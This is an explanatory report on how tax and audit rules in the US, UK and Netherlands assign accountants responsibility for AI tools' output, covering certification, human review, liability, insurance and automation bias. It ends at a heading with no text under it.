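CCAB used AI tools to write the draft, partly to get accountants talking about it. Its ethics group combined passages from several tools' versions, and technical specialists from the five bodies checked the result. The published text still has "took" for "tool" and "beach" for "breach". These typos are harmless and look more like human errors than AI ones, but they show that several expert reviewers can miss mistakes in the same document. CCAB scheduled an online event for 25 September 2026 to discuss the responses, according to ICAEW's *CCAB launches AI hub*.

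### Rules for tax advisers

In the United States, the main conduct rules for tax professionals are in Treasury Circular 230, which applies to "practitioners". The IRS's *Drawing the Line* explains that this category covers professionals who represent taxpayers before the IRS, but not everyone who is paid to prepare returns. Maria's CPA would normally be a practitioner. A seasonal preparer with no professional licence might not be, but both must carry out the special checks for head of household status and the child tax credit.

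Circular 230 contains no special rules for AI. In June 2026 the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces it, issued an alert on how the existing duties apply. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* sets out the alert beside the regulations, and acknowledges help from NotebookLM, an AI research tool. The most relevant sections are these:

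- Section 10.22 requires due diligence in preparing, approving and filing returns. The alert interprets this as a duty to check the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces.
- Section 10.35 requires competence, which according to the alert includes understanding how an AI system works and where it fails.
- Section 10.36 makes the people in charge of a firm's tax practice take reasonable steps to set up adequate procedures. The alert adds that these should include vetting tools from outside suppliers.
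- Section 10.37 forbids a practitioner giving written advice to rely on someone else's statements or findings if that would be unreasonable. The alert warns that relying on a tool whose workings are opaque may be unreasonable.

Section 10.22 also presumes that a practitioner was diligent if she relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. Software is not a person, so a practitioner who relied on a tool probably can't claim this protection. She would have to show her diligence another way, for instance with records of how the firm tested the tool.

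A practitioner can also break the rules even when the return is correct. Uploading Maria's wage statement to a public chatbot could be an unauthorised disclosure of her tax information, which carries civil and criminal penalties. Charging her for four hours' work when the tool finished in ten minutes could breach the ban on unconscionable fees, depending on the facts.

The alert changes no regulation, and Western CPE, a training company, notes that the IRS has not proposed to change Circular 230. In *Better late than never*, the lawyers Covino and Reimer (2026) think the point of the guidance is that nothing in it is new.

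AICPA members must also follow the institute's tax standards. A 2024 revision covers reliance on tools, according to AI Lab Library's *AICPA Confidentiality Rule (ET §1.700.001)*, a self-published study guide. Broadly, a member may rely on a tool but must still use her own judgement and take due care.

In the United Kingdom, members of seven professional bodies must follow a shared code, Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT), when they do tax work (ICAS, *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work*). ICAEW's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT to the ethical use* (2026) supplements the code with guidance on AI. It says members are "ultimately responsible" for their work and should treat a tool's output as if a less experienced colleague had prepared it. They should also consider keeping copies of relevant web pages and of their instructions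 to the tool, which can later show that they took reasonable care. The guidance doesn't forbid software that can submit a tax return without human review, but suggests that members learn which steps it automates and review the data and the draft before submission.

The table shows which of these texts bind accountants and how each one covers AI.

| Text | Who it applies to | Status | How it covers AI |
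|---|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1 and ISA 220 | Auditors in countries that adopt them | Binding | Through rules on technology and supervision |
| PCAOB audit standards | Auditors of US listed companies | Binding | Through rules on supervision and data analysis |
| QC 1000 | Firms in any country that do audits or other engagements under PCAOB standards | Binding from 15 December 2026 | Through rules on a firm's resources |
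| FRC guidance of 2026 | UK auditors | Guidance | By name |
| International ethics code | Members of bodies that adopt it | Binding | Through rules on technology |
| AICPA code and tax standards | AICPA members | Binding | Through rules on competence and tools |
| AICPA questions and answers | AICPA members | Guidance | Through advice on technology |
| CCAB statement of June 2026 | Members of five UK and Irish bodies | Draft guidance | By name |
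| Circular 230 | US tax practitioners | Binding | Through general duties |
| IRS alert of June 2026 | US tax practitioners | Guidance | By name |
| PCRT | Members of seven UK bodies | Binding | Through general principles |
| PCRT guidance on AI | Members of seven UK bodies | Guidance | By name |

All the texts that cover AI by name are guidance, but they still carry some weight because they show what a regulator or professional body expects of a careful accountant. In ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, lawyers advise firms to treat the FRC's guidance as a compliance priority because the FRC intends to build on it.

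### Why the signatory needs a basis for reliance

The texts differ in detail, but the same argument supports most of them:

1. The signatory vouches for the whole piece of work.
2. A tool owes no professional duty to anyone.
3. Due care requires a professional to have a reasonable basis for relying on work she didn't do herself.
4. The signatory therefore needs such a basis for every part of the work that a tool did.

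Vouching for work does not guarantee that it is correct. An audit opinion gives reasonable assurance, and a paid preparer's declaration on a US tax return is based on the information she knows about. But neither excludes work done by software. If another firm audited a subsidiary, a US lead auditor can sometimes say so in her report and leave responsibility for that part to the other firm. The other firm can take responsibility because it is licensed, issues its own report and can be sued. An AI tool has no licence and cannot be sued, so the auditor remains responsible for its work.

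The vendor is a better candidate for sharing responsibility, since it is a company with money and a reputation. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Artificial Intelligence and trust in the Chartered Accountancy profession* rules this out, saying that accountants can't delegate accountability to systems, models or vendors. This is the profession's current position, and it could change. A government could license tax software and make vendors compensate taxpayers for its errors. An accountant might then reasonably rely on the licence for the calculations, much as she relies on another audit firm, but she would still have to find out facts such as where Maria's son lived.

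The second premise supports the argument less than it seems to, because human assistants owe professional duties too, and the signatory still has to supervise them. The premise only rules out trusting the tool because of its professional standing.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Section 10.37 applies it to written tax advice, and the international code applies it to the output of technology generally. A reasonable basis is one that a competent colleague with the same information would accept. That colleague would not accept "the tool is usually right" unless someone had measured how often it was right on similar work.

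### Why the argument doesn't require checking everything

A firm that prepares 800 returns with 60 calculated lines each doesn't have to redo all 48,000 calculations. Its tests of the tax engine give it good reason to rely on the arithmetic, and it can check a small sample in case something has changed.

Clients still need to provide evidence for the facts about them, but the CPA doesn't always need to collect it. The tool could send every client a questionnaire and show the CPA the answers that affect a credit or differ from last year's.

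Companies that use AI to prepare their own accounts have other ways to establish a basis for relying on its output. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) lists five that Amie Thuener, Alphabet's corporate controller, described at a conference. The company can have a person review the output, run test data with known answers, compare the results with those of a second AI model, use ordinary data analysis to look for anomalies, or pay an independent third party to assess the model. Only the first requires a person to review the output itself. KPMG expects companies to shift gradually from human review to automated checks as their confidence grows. This forecast, from a firm that also advises on AI, is plausible, but the checks differ in strength, and a second model may share the first one's mistakes.

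Some guidance requires more review than the argument does. According to the IRS alert, practitioners "must thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before sending them to a client or the IRS. In its draft, CCAB tells accountants to "always fact check" AI output. ICAEW's guidance instead recommends due diligence based on risk. A firm can reconcile these positions by matching its review to the kind of output. A language model writes each letter afresh, so good letters to 50 clients are weak evidence about the next one, and somebody should read it. A tax engine applies the same code to every client, so one good test can cover thousands of figures.

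### When the firm can't see inside the model

One objection to holding accounting firms responsible for an AI tool's work is that most cannot inspect the model inside a tool they buy. The vendor may rent the model from an AI company and know little about how it works. According to Jones, ICAEW has warned that independent assurance over outside products may be hard to get because the market is so young, and that audit firms need to know where a developer's responsibilities end and theirs begin.

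Accountants have always relied on things they can't inspect. Few have read the source code of their tax software, and a partner can't see how a trainee reasons. She gives the trainee increasingly difficult work and checks the results. A firm can test an AI tool the same way, using old files with known answers, and most firms would gain little from access to the model's internal numbers. CCAB suggests pressing vendors for "model cards", documents that describe a model's risks and biases. Vendors write these themselves, but they are useful for choosing what to test.

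The objection is stronger when the tool keeps changing. A trainee who was careful in March will probably still be careful in April, but a vendor can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name or appearance. The firm's earlier tests were then done on a tool it no longer uses. ICAEW's guidance recommends caution with an updated tool until somebody has shown that it works at least as well as the old version. A firm can only follow this advice if it knows about the update, so it should ask the vendor to promise notice of changes. It can also rerun a short set of test cases every month.

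Testing is also expensive for a small practice. One independent laboratory could test a product better than thousands of firms each testing it themselves. Accountants already use a similar arrangement for payroll companies and other suppliers, whose own auditors report on their controls. Those reports cover, for example, who can change the software, but they don't usually measure how often an AI model misreads a contract.

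The firm is still responsible for the work. A firm that can neither test a tool nor check its output has no basis for relying on it and should use it for something else. It could reasonably use an opaque tool to suggest questions for Maria, because a poor question wastes a few minutes and a person decides what to do with the answer.

### Errors a reviewer had no fair chance to find

Suppose the CPA received 40 returns on the last day of the filing season, with five minutes for each, and the tool didn't show which answers it had copied from the previous year. Making her responsible for every error would let the firm and the vendor avoid blame, and the firm would also save money on preparation.

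Few of the rules punish an accountant simply for being wrong. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the accountant took reasonable care, and an error that no reasonable check would have revealed is not negligent. Discipline under Circular 230 generally requires conduct that was wilful, reckless or grossly incompetent. Auditors face a stricter test in one respect, because a rule the SEC approved in August 2024 lets the PCAOB penalise an individual who negligently contributes to a firm's violation, where it previously had to prove recklessness.

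The people who set the deadline can also be responsible. Section 10.36 lets the IRS discipline those in charge of a tax practice who fail to set up adequate procedures, or who ignore a pattern of violations that they know or should know about. ISQM 1 places similar duties on audit firms. But under section 10.36, an owner who carelessly allows five minutes for a return may escape discipline unless the carelessness amounts to recklessness or gross incompetence.

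The rule that "the signatory is responsible" is therefore incomplete. A signatory with enough authority can refuse to sign, so she deserves some of the blame if she signs without a basis for relying on the work, even if she was busy. A junior reviewer has less power to refuse, so before a firm blames her, it should be able to show that she had the source documents, enough time and a way to see what the tool had done.

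Most firms may lack this evidence. In 2025 the FRC reviewed six large audit firms and found that none monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits, according to Board Agenda. A disciplinary panel would struggle to tell a careless reviewer from an overloaded one if the firm had never measured how many errors its reviewers normally catch.

### What vendors and insurers will pay for

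Vendors generally agree with regulators that the accountant is responsible. *AI ethics and compliance*, a guide from the accounting software company Sage, says that practices remain responsible for their work even if an AI tool helped to produce it. This is advice on a company's website, not a contract term, but standard software contracts also limit the vendor's responsibility. They commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Large firms may negotiate better terms, and a court may refuse to enforce an unfair one.

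Some consumer tax software comes with a guarantee. Intuit has long promised to pay penalties and interest caused by a calculation error in TurboTax, its product for people who prepare their own returns. A promise like that would not have helped Maria, whose return had no calculation error.

A firm that supplies faulty work can lose money even without a lawsuit. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte Australia that included invented quotations and references to reports that didn't exist. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, as the IRS alert recounts. HeplerBroom (2026), a US law firm's paper on accounting malpractice, lists relying on AI output without enough human verification among the newer risks accountants face.

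Professional indemnity insurance, usually called malpractice insurance in the US, pays for clients' claims and the cost of defending against them, but usually not for a regulator's fines. A typical policy covers negligence in the firm's professional services regardless of which tools the staff used, so it may well cover an AI error. But some insurers have begun to draft exclusions for losses connected with AI, and a broad exclusion could remove cover from a firm whose bookkeeping software includes an AI feature the firm didn't request. Insurers may also ask about AI use when a firm applies. A partner who says the firm uses no AI could put the cover at risk if her staff are using AI tools she doesn't know about.

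When a tool repeats an error across many clients, a cap on the vendor's liability can leave most of the loss uncovered. For example, a firm might pay $3,000 a year for a tool that makes the same mistake on 200 clients' returns, costing each client $500 in penalties and corrections. The clients lose $100,000 in total, but if the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor pays at most $3,000.

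The insurer's share of the rest may depend on whether the policy treats the losses as one claim or 200. Suppose the firm has to bear the first $5,000 of each claim. The insurer then pays nothing on 200 separate claims of $500. If the policy combines claims with a common cause, the firm bears $5,000 in total and the insurer covers most of the remainder. A firm that uses one tool for all its clients should check its policy's wording before the filing season.

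## How auditors decide how much checking an AI tool needs

Because redoing all of an AI tool's work would defeat the purpose of using it, an audit firm has to decide how much checking is enough. The FRC issued its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* on 30 March 2026 to help with that decision. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), it is the first such guidance from any audit regulator, and the FRC did not write it in response to failures in actual audits. The guidance is for the central teams that build a firm's tools and write its audit methods.

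### Three ways a tool can weaken an audit

The most obvious danger is that the tool produces something wrong or incomplete, which the FRC calls the risk of deficient output. The cause may be the model or its instructions. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess each of a client's internal checks separately and then combine the results, but the tool isn't told to look for weaknesses that the checks share. If the same bookkeeper performs all five checks at the joinery company, each may look adequate on its own, and the tool may rate the whole system too highly.

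The risk of misuse is that a person draws the wrong conclusion from sound output. Suppose a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the lease clauses. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contract may miss a clause that requires the client to pay for repairs. She might also treat a tool's list of audit risks as final when her firm meant it only as an aid to her own thinking.

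With a non-compliant methodology, the tool works and the auditor follows the firm's manual, but the manual allows something that doesn't meet auditing standards. For example, if the tool scans the sales ledger and finds no unusual entries, the manual might let the auditor treat that as proof that the sales took place.

These problems need different remedies. An auditor who misunderstands what a summary covers will still misunderstand it if the model becomes more accurate, and better training won't help if it teaches her to follow a bad manual.

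### Four safeguards

The FRC groups the safeguards against deficient output into four categories.

| Safeguard | What the firm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Builds the tool to suit the task | The tool must cite a passage for every statement |
| Certification | Tests and approves the tool for a stated use | The firm runs it on contracts from several industries |
| Staff education and governance | Trains staff and limits how they use the tool | Auditors must choose their instructions from a tested library |
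| Human review or oversight | Has a person check the final output or the steps towards it | An auditor compares the summary with the source |

A firm can rely less on one safeguard, such as human review, if another, such as the tool's design, is strong. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 statements and 50 are wrong. An automatic check catches 20 of the errors, and a reviewer catches 18 of the remaining 30, which leaves 12. The firm then redesigns the tool so that it makes only 20 errors. If the automatic check catches 8 of these, 12 remain without any human review, the same number as the old design left after review.

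The calculation assumes that the automatic check catches the same share of errors in both versions. But a redesign may remove the errors that are easy to detect and leave the hardest ones, so the firm would have to test the new version before cutting the review.

When auditors write their own instructions, the firm's central tests are less informative because nobody tested those instructions. The FRC says more extensive review may then be appropriate. It also suggests that every tool may need something from each category.

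Small firms have fewer safeguards to choose from. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and technology, pointed out that the FRC's guidance assumes teams of specialists that smaller firms don't have. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, wanted more guidance on dealing with vendors, since most AI tools in audit are features of products that firms already buy. He also thought the guidance gave too little space to automation bias. A firm that can't influence a tool's design or test it thoroughly has to rely mostly on training and review.

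### Certification before the audit

Certification is a firm's own testing and approval of a tool for a stated use. A tool certified for summarising board minutes needs separate approval to summarise leases, although some of the tests may cover both uses.

The firm looks at what goes into the tool, how its parts fit together and what comes out. It usually can't examine the data that trained the language model, because the model's developer keeps it private, so it relies more on testing the output. The FRC suggests testing the tool on ordinary cases, extreme cases, a wide variety of clients and cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It sets no pass mark. The number and seriousness of the errors a firm can tolerate depend on how auditors will use the output and how closely they will review it.

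A firm may need to recertify a tool if an update materially changes its performance, if auditors want to use it for something new or if problems appear. Firms can try a tool with a few teams before they fully certify it. These teams often carry out the conventional procedure in full at the same time, so that the audit doesn't depend on the tool.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest UK audit firms certified their automated tools, based mostly on information from 2024. All six tested tools before use, but some had no formal written policy, and only two recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form. One firm required a new certification at least every three years. Two asked the person in charge of each tool to confirm annually whether anything significant had changed. Otherwise, firms tended to rely on that person to notice such changes. Some older tools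 had never been through the formal process.

Most of these tools did not use generative AI, which the firms were then using mainly for chatbots and other office tasks. The firms accepted that their existing tests might not cover the new risks from generative AI and planned to add more tests. The review is therefore weak evidence about how well the firms certify language models today.

### Review and oversight during the audit

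Certification covers a tool's use on many audits, while review and oversight apply to one piece of work. In a review, a person with the right knowledge examines the final output. She may form her own view first, for example by listing the main risks before reading the tool's list. Oversight happens while an agent is still working, at control points where it must stop for a person.

A control point can come when an intermediate result is ready, before the agent takes a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or work. The FRC advises firms to choose these points by considering where the main errors are likely, whether a person could prevent them there, and how much the errors would harm the audit.

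Suppose an agent checks what customers owe the joinery company. It extracts the list of unpaid invoices, chooses 40 customers, emails them to confirm their balances and adds up the differences. The auditor should check the list before the agent chooses from it, because any customer missing from the list will be missing from every later step. She should also approve the emails before the agent sends them, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Pausing to check the addition would achieve little, since ordinary software adds reliably.

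Each additional control point requires a decision that an auditor can get wrong, so adding more is not always safer. The FRC lists poor decisions at control points among the causes of deficient output. An auditor who doesn't understand what the agent is trying to do may authorise the wrong step.

### Board minutes that the auditor still reads

The FRC applies these ideas to two hypothetical tools. One is the tool described earlier that summarises a client's board minutes and cites the passage behind each statement. It first summarises each meeting, then looks for themes across all the meetings, and finally combines the results. A worry about a customer that takes up one line in each of six meetings might be left out of every individual summary but could emerge at the second stage. The model is instructed to include a matter when its relevance is uncertain.

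The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries, and auditors must use its prewritten instructions. The auditor still has to read the minutes herself. She looks more closely at the source passages for any statement that surprises her or affects her assessment of risk.

The tool may therefore save little time. Its main benefits are that it directs her attention to the important passages and may pick up something she would have missed. The imaginary firm considered building a more complex tool that might have let auditors skip reading the minutes. It doubted that current models would be consistent enough, and judged that having a person read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed.

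A firm can certify a tool whose summaries sometimes leave things out if the auditor also reads the minutes, because she should notice an important omission. If auditors began to rely on the summary alone, the tool would no longer be good enough, even if its accuracy had not changed. The firm should therefore confirm that auditors do read the minutes.

The remaining danger is that an auditor might misuse the summary by treating it as a full account of the client's year and skipping other work. The firm deals with this through training. It considers the risk of a non-compliant methodology fairly low, because the tool adds to a procedure auditors already had to perform.

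### Contracts that nobody checks one by one

The FRC's other tool helps auditors test revenue. Auditors usually read a sample of contracts to see whether the client has recorded the income correctly, and the tool chooses the contracts most likely to cause problems.

It first splits the contracts into labelled passages. A language model then extracts signs of risk. Some are clear, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit, but others need interpretation, such as whether the customer takes control of the goods gradually. The model assesses each of these with a separate set of instructions and refers uncertain cases to a person. Finally, an ordinary calculator turns the results into a score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

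Nobody checks whether the tool has classified each contract correctly. The auditor only considers whether the overall selection fits what she knows about the client. The firm's confidence has to come from elsewhere:

- Accounting specialists choose the signs of risk and decide how many points each is worth.
- The firm tests how accurately the model extracts and assesses the passages. It includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model asks for help.
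- The model refers doubtful passages to the auditor during the audit.
- The threshold is low enough to allow for some mistakes.
- The auditor tests the selected contracts thoroughly and watches for signs that the tool has misjudged others.

A lower threshold can compensate for the model's errors. Suppose a contract has a refund clause worth 3 points, a bonus worth 2 and a long term worth 1, for a total of 6. If the model overlooks the refund clause, the score falls to 3. The contract would then miss a threshold of 5 but still meet a threshold of 2. The lower threshold also brings in more harmless contracts, so the auditor has more to read.

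A low threshold doesn't help detect a risk that isn't in the documents. If the salesman has privately agreed to take the tables back until June, that agreement adds no points to the contract's score. Referring uncertain cases to a person is also an imperfect safeguard, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

The weakest part of the example is how it treats contracts below the threshold. The auditor is supposed to stay alert for problems among them while she tests the contracts above the threshold. She could learn more by also reading a random selection of the low-scoring contracts. If she read 60 and found none that were high-risk, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the low-scoring contracts were high-risk. In a group of 900, that could still be up to 45, so she would need a larger selection or other evidence if a few of them could be material. The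 FRC says its examples don't include every useful safeguard, and a firm could easily add this one.

### Every transaction or a sample

Large firms increasingly use software to examine all of a client's transactions. The business journalist Christopher Alkan reports that EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, and that EY gave part of this work to AI agents in April 2026. KPMG's head of AI for audit told him the firm was moving towards analysing full datasets instead of samples.

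The FRC warns that when auditors analyse every transaction instead of testing a few, their findings about each item may be less conclusive. Testing a few, however, can miss problems in the rest. Suppose a company records 10,000 sales, of which 100 are fictitious, and an auditor picks 60 at random. She reads the customer's order, a signed delivery note and the record of payment for each one, so she has strong evidence about those 60 sales. But there is a 55% chance that her sample contains none of the fictitious ones.

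A tool scans all 10,000 sales for unusual patterns. It flags 80 fictitious sales and misses another 20. It also mistakenly flags 198 genuine sales, or 2% of them. Only 29% of the 278 flagged sales are fictitious, so somebody has to investigate each one to establish whether it is.

The tool is most useful for deciding where to look. If the auditor investigates 60 flagged sales chosen at random, she should find about 17 fictitious ones, whereas 60 chosen at random from the whole list would on average include fewer than one. But she can use her random sample of the whole list to estimate the error in all 10,000 sales, which she can't do from the flagged sales alone.

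The source of the data matters as much as the amount. If an employee invents a sale and creates a false dispatch record for it, a tool that compares the two will find that they match. A delivery note signed by the customer is better evidence because it comes from outside the company.

Auditors don't always take this further step. *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025), a report by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, describes auditors who used software to compare movements of goods with bank transactions. The software found outliers that exceeded the auditors' own limit for investigation. The auditors did not follow up all the material ones, and for those they did examine, they did not check external delivery notes to see whether the goods had left. Their analysis covered far more transactions than a sample would have, but they still lacked evidence about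 the material outliers.

### When a tool that makes more errors may be acceptable

The purpose of an audit is to reduce audit risk, the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material error, to an acceptably low level. The FRC therefore concludes that a firm may accept a tool that is more likely to produce deficient output if, after allowing for those deficiencies, the audit risk is lower than it would be with another method.

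Suppose there is a 10% chance that a client's revenue contains a material error. A conventional sample would detect the error 70% of the time, so the audit risk is 10% × 30%, or 3%. An AI tool would detect it 90% of the time when its output is sound, but only 30% of the time when its output is deficient.

| Method | Chance of detecting a material error | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional sample | 70% | 3.0% |
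| Tool with sound output every time | 90% | 1.0% |
| Tool with deficient output in 10% of audits, whether or not there is a material error | 84% | 1.6% |
| Tool with deficient output in 50% of the audits that contain a material error | 60% | 4.0% |

In the third row, the tool fails in one audit out of ten and still nearly halves the risk. It would remain better than the sample until it failed in a third of audits, so a firm that rejected it because it sometimes fails would end up with a worse audit.

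The last row shows how the argument can go wrong. The tool fails in only 10% of audits overall, but mostly in those where there is something to find. This is quite plausible, since an unusual contract may lead both the client's bookkeeper and the tool to make mistakes. The third and fourth rows have the same overall error rate, so that rate can't show whether the tool makes the audit safer.

### What a firm would have to measure

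To know that a tool reduces audit risk, a firm would need answers to four questions:

- How often does each method detect a material error that is known to be there?
- How often is the tool's output deficient in those cases, as opposed to ordinary ones?
- How often do auditors notice that the output is deficient?
- Do they do less of their other work because they have the tool?

A firm could plant errors in copies of old audit files and have separate teams look for them with and without the tool. It would need roughly 140 files for each method to distinguish reliably between detection rates of 70% and 84%. Waiting for real failures would take far longer, because most undetected errors never become public.

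None of the six firms in the FRC's 2025 review formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically because they needed the figure for software licences. One firm also compared usage with targets, which shows whether auditors have adopted a tool but not whether it helps them. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that the FRC planned a further review for 2026, covering generative AI at the eight largest firms.

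In a KPMG trial, 100 AI agents reviewed a major corporate client's financial statements at the same time as a human team, according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, which relies on a *Financial Times* report. KPMG's head of UK audit said the agents went deeper and sometimes asked better questions. People instructed the agents, supplied earlier data and checked their work throughout, and an accountant had to step in when an agent failed on a regulatory point.

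The trial suggests that agents can add something to an audit. It can't show which method carries less audit risk, because it covered one company and nobody knew in advance what errors there were. KPMG also has an interest in a favorable result because it hopes to sell AI audits. The firm plans to add 20 more companies to the trial, and the results would be more informative if it planted errors in the test data.

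The FRC's conclusion is logically sound, but firms will find it hard to apply. The FRC acknowledges that it may be impossible to compare numerically how persuasive AI and conventional procedures are, and leaves the comparison to professional judgement. A firm that saves money by using a tool has a reason to judge it generously. Until the firm has tested the tool on known errors, it would be safer to use it alongside the older procedure than to replace that procedure.

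### The Dutch regulator's building blocks

The AFM starts from the firm and its data. It visited 11 firms with an ordinary audit licence and two that are also licensed to audit public interest entities, such as listed companies. It then described 12 "building blocks" in four groups.

| Group | Building blocks | A problem the AFM found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Secure the firm's information, write a policy on tools, monitor their effect on audit quality | Firms had actual usage data for only 20% of tools |
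| Input data | Test the client's IT controls, confirm that the data is reliable, document how it reaches the tool | Some auditors used data from poorly controlled systems without resolving their doubts |
| Use of tools | Train staff, include tools in the audit plan, follow up the results | Some auditors did not investigate material outliers |
| Use of AI | Deploy AI safely, make its results verifiable or replicable, keep the auditor responsible | Convincing output can lead users to rely on it too much |

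The AFM says the first three groups must be firmly in place before a firm deploys generative AI. Under the FRC's approach, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The AFM's approach seems stricter, but the two differ mostly in emphasis because the AFM lets firms decide which blocks they need.

The AFM gives much more practical detail about data. Suppose a client has 1,000 contracts but a faulty transfer sends only 940 to the FRC's scoring tool. The tool could classify all 940 correctly, and its certification tests would not reveal that 60 were missing. Comparing the number of contracts in the client's system and in the tool takes a minute and would expose the fault. The AFM recommends checks of this kind whenever data moves from one system to another.

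It also gives a useful example of monitoring, a dashboard at one firm that shows a board member the significant outliers a tool has found and how the auditors dealt with them. This comes closer to measuring audit quality than counting users does, although it can't show errors the tool missed.

The AFM considers it essential that someone can verify or reproduce results that serve as audit evidence. Verification is the stronger test, since a tool can repeat the same mistake. The FRC's contract tool could probably satisfy the AFM, because it cites the passages behind each score. The AFM doesn't require a person to check every result either, but the auditor must decide when to check further.

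According to Alkan, the AFM made AI tools in audits a priority for its supervision in 2026. Dutch firms can therefore expect inspectors to ask about them.

### How much to document

The FRC had already published guidance on documenting AI tools in June 2025, with an example of a tool that tests accounting entries. The FRC's *AI in Audit* (2025) links the amount of documentation to how the auditor uses the tool. If a language model researches a client's industry and the auditor checks all its output against the cited sources, she may need to write less about the tool, because her evidence comes from the sources. The FRC also warns that excessive documentation takes time away from more useful work.

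According to ICAEW's *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit*, how well anyone must be able to explain a tool's output also depends on its use. The FRC's *AI in Audit* adds no requirements, and the FRC will still assess firms only against the auditing and quality management standards.

For the contract tool, a firm could divide the records between the audit file and a central file. The audit file would state that the auditor used the tool and why it suited this client. It would also list the contracts the tool selected, their signs of risk and the tests she performed. The firm would keep the certification results centrally, so that 200 audit files don't each contain a copy. The AFM also commends auditors who record the tool's version and settings. If a firm later discovers a fault in one version, this record would help it find the audits that used that version.

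### Insights and the auditor's independence

A tool that processes all of a client's transactions may find things that are valuable to the client but have little to do with the audit. It might show that the joinery company pays 15% more for timber than it needs to, or that one customer always pays late. Clients like this information, and the AFM lists it among the attractions of auditing tools.

It can also threaten the auditor's independence. Auditors have long told clients about problems they find, such as a supplier the company paid twice. But if the auditor recommends a new timber supplier and the company simply follows her advice, she may in effect be making management's decisions, which auditors must not do. UK rules also prevent auditors from selling most other services to listed companies, banks and insurers. A firm that offered such a client regular reports on how to cut costs might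 be providing a consulting service.

The FRC has issued separate guidance on sharing insights from AI with companies under audit. ITPro reports that the regulator told auditors to protect their independence and meet regulatory requirements when they use the technology. Mark Babington, the FRC's head of regulatory standards, accepted that AI can improve both the audit and the insights clients receive, so the FRC's concern is how auditors share those insights.

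A firm can apply this by reviewing each finding before it reaches the client. The partner could pass on the duplicate payment, which is an error in the accounts and may reveal a weak internal check. She could mention the timber prices as a fact and let the company decide what to do. She should be much more careful if the tool has compared those prices with what the firm's other clients pay, since that information is confidential.

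## Why reviewers miss AI errors

Human review protects a client only if the reviewer recognises errors. Reviewers missed errors long before AI, but AI tools change which errors reach them and what those errors look like.

### Automation bias and its lookalikes

The international ethics code for accountants defines automation bias as favouring a machine's output even when other information raises doubts about it. The code recognises this as a threat to objectivity, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*.

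Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI and software security, describes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. (Bookkeepers use the same names for different mistakes in a ledger.)

Suppose a tool reads the joinery company's contract with the shop and reports that the shop can't return the tables, although page 9 says it can. If the reviewer approves the report, automation bias is only one possible explanation. The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, in which the reviewer rejects a correct answer from the tool.

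| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | She remembered that the shop returned tables last year, but accepted the tool's answer anyway |
| Carelessness | She was skimming, and would have approved the same answer from a trainee |
| Justified trust | Her firm had tested the tool on 500 similar contracts and found one error, so she spent her time on riskier work |
| Under-reliance | The tool correctly reported the refund clause, but she dismissed the report because it came from software |

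Reviewers whose trust in a tool is justified will still miss some errors, so one missed error doesn't prove that a reviewer was biased. Researchers can distinguish justified trust from bias by giving people identical work and changing only who or what they say produced it.

### Polished work is harder to review

Reviewers decide where to concentrate by how the work looks. A trainee who doesn't understand a lease may leave a gap in the schedule or write "check with Anna" in the margin. A language model can write equally smooth sentences whether or not it has read the lease correctly. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI output "looks excellent everywhere", which makes it hard to find the parts that need scrutiny. This is an opinion article, but other research lends it some support. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of knowledge work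 in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least learning.

A tool's reputation can have a similar effect. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors who thought a data analysis tool was sophisticated leaned towards the conclusion their client preferred. The researchers attributed this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality affects opinions of others. The effect disappeared when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors were overlooking evidence of errors. A short warning from a partner before the review is worth trying because it takes almost no time.

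### Rare errors

Psychologists have found that people searching images, such as X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Accounting reviewers probably have the same problem, because someone who has found nothing wrong in 300 entries has little reason to expect an error in the next one. The size of the effect may differ, since reading a ledger is a different task from searching an image.

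Suppose a tool codes 1,000 transactions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who expects errors catches 80% of them and leaves 10. A better version of the tool gets only 10 wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 40%, which leaves 6. The tool makes 80% fewer errors, but the finished books contain only 40% fewer. The firm is still better off and might reasonably spend less time on this review, but it would be wrong to assume that the reviewer still catches 80%.

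Reviewers also get poor feedback. If a reviewer approves a wrong entry and nobody notices, it looks to her like another correct one, so her confidence in the tool can grow even if its accuracy stays the same.

### Seeing the tool's answer first

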